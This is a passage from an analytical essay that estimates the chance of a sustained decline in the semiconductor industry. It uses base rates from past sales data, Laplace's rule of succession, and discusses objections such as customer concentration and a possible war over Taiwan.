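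Forecasters also disagree about whether price-performance can keep improving once spending stops growing. Each new generation of chips has required more research, and chip sales pay for most of it. If research budgets stopped growing, progress could fall well below 1.4-fold a year. But phones and other products also pay for chip research, and the current boom is funding work that will not reach customers until the 2030s. AI spending could also keep growing slowly as more people use AI.

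Past slumps give some support to the more optimistic view, because American research investment was higher after each major cut in capital spending than before it. But none of those cuts lasted for decades, so they can't show what a permanent plateau would do. Sales forecasts through 2027 do not yet show a plateau. Spending can't multiply indefinitely, so the argument that growth will slow is more convincing than its estimate of the year.

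The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* predicts that progress in chips will stop in perhaps 30 years because engineers will have run out of worthwhile improvements. Other manufacturers would then catch up with the leaders, competition would lower prices, and buyers could use the same hardware for decades.

Slower progress could itself cause a sustained decline in the industry, because chips would be replaced less often. Suppose a data center has 1 million chips and replaces them every five years, which means buying 200,000 a year. If chips last 20 years instead, it needs only 50,000 a year. Replacement sales would fall by 75%, and lower prices would reduce revenue further. Forecasters should therefore not assume, when slower progress and a shrinking industry occur together, that the shrinking industry is the cause.

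### A base rate for sustained decline

None of these models estimates how likely a sustained decline is. The simplest way to estimate this is from how often sustained declines have begun in the past. WSTS sales data start in 1978, and world sales have since passed every yearly peak up to and including 2025 within five years. A sustained decline could have begun in any of those 48 years, but none did.

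Zero cases in 48 years does not mean zero risk. The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, its estimated chance in the next trial is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For the chip industry, the chance that a sustained decline begins in a given year is:

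(0 + 1) ÷ (48 + 2) = 2%

Over ten years, the same method gives about 17%. The rule assumes that every year carries the same risk, that years are independent, and that, before any data, every level of risk was equally likely. The last assumption matters when there are no past cases. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, favors very low and very high risks and gives about 1% a year, or 9% over ten years.

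### Objections to the base rate

It makes more sense to count slumps than years, because the industry was in little danger of a sustained decline in a year of strong growth. The 48 years are therefore not 48 independent tests, and counting slumps leaves far fewer.

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Sustained declines | Estimated chance in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year from 1978 to 2025 | 48 | 0 | 2% |
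| Each of the world slumps since 1984 listed earlier | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Each of those slumps with a fall of more than 20% | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The first two rows are consistent, since seven slumps since 1984 is about one every six years, and an 11% chance every six years is close to 2% a year. But a forecaster who expects the present boom to end soon should start from 11% rather than 2% a year, or higher than 11% if the fall looks deep. The 33% in the last row comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, because one case is very little evidence.

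Adding older cases changes the estimate less than one might expect. Caldwell's American radio figures begin in 1922, and dollar sales of radios entered a sustained decline after 1929. One decline in the 104 years from 1922 to 2025 gives an estimate of 1.9% a year. Counting the fall in military electronics after 1945 as a second raises it to 2.8%. These cases are only a rough check because they cover one country and very different products. Still, they do not suggest that 2% is far too low.

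Another problem is that forecasters have observed the chip industry only while it was growing. It attracted attention because it succeeded, and its early growth of 17% a year made it easy to regain earlier peaks after a downturn. The vacuum tube industry also grew for decades before transistors replaced most of its products. Kurzweil points out that computing kept improving through that change, so an industry can decline permanently without slowing progress in computing.

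The industry's slower growth after 1995 partly answers this objection. Using only the years from 1996 to 2025, when growth was usually much slower, the rule gives 3% a year:

(0 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2) = 3.1%

Those years include the crash of 2001, but the recovery depended on sales growing 28% in 2004, and the next crash may not be followed by a similar rebound.

The customers have also changed. Earlier recoveries relied on millions of households and businesses buying computers and phones, while five companies now own most of the world's AI computing power. If they cut spending together, the decline could be deeper and longer than before. The US government bought every integrated circuit in 1962, and commercial customers later took over, but that market was worth only $4 million. Replacing hundreds of billions of dollars in orders would be much harder.

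Today's other customers would offer some protection. High memory prices have reduced sales of phones and PCs, so cheaper memory would probably bring many of those buyers back. Their purchases would support the number of chips sold more than the dollar value of sales. The chance of a sustained decline in dollar sales after the present price spike is therefore probably well above 2% a year, while the chance of a sustained fall in real output is lower.

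A past frequency also can't account for causes that have never occurred. The most serious is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Forecasters have to estimate this risk separately and add it. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a war that stopped Taiwanese production for years would raise the total yearly chance of a sustained fall in output by at most one percentage point.

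Such a war would also affect the measures differently from a glut, because shortages could raise prices so much that dollar sales rose even as production collapsed. The closest precedent is the wartime halt to civilian radio production in the United States, which ended in a quick recovery. But the radio makers' factories had survived and spent the war making military equipment. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, replacing even one would typically take two to four years, and chipmakers everywhere would be competing for the same machines.
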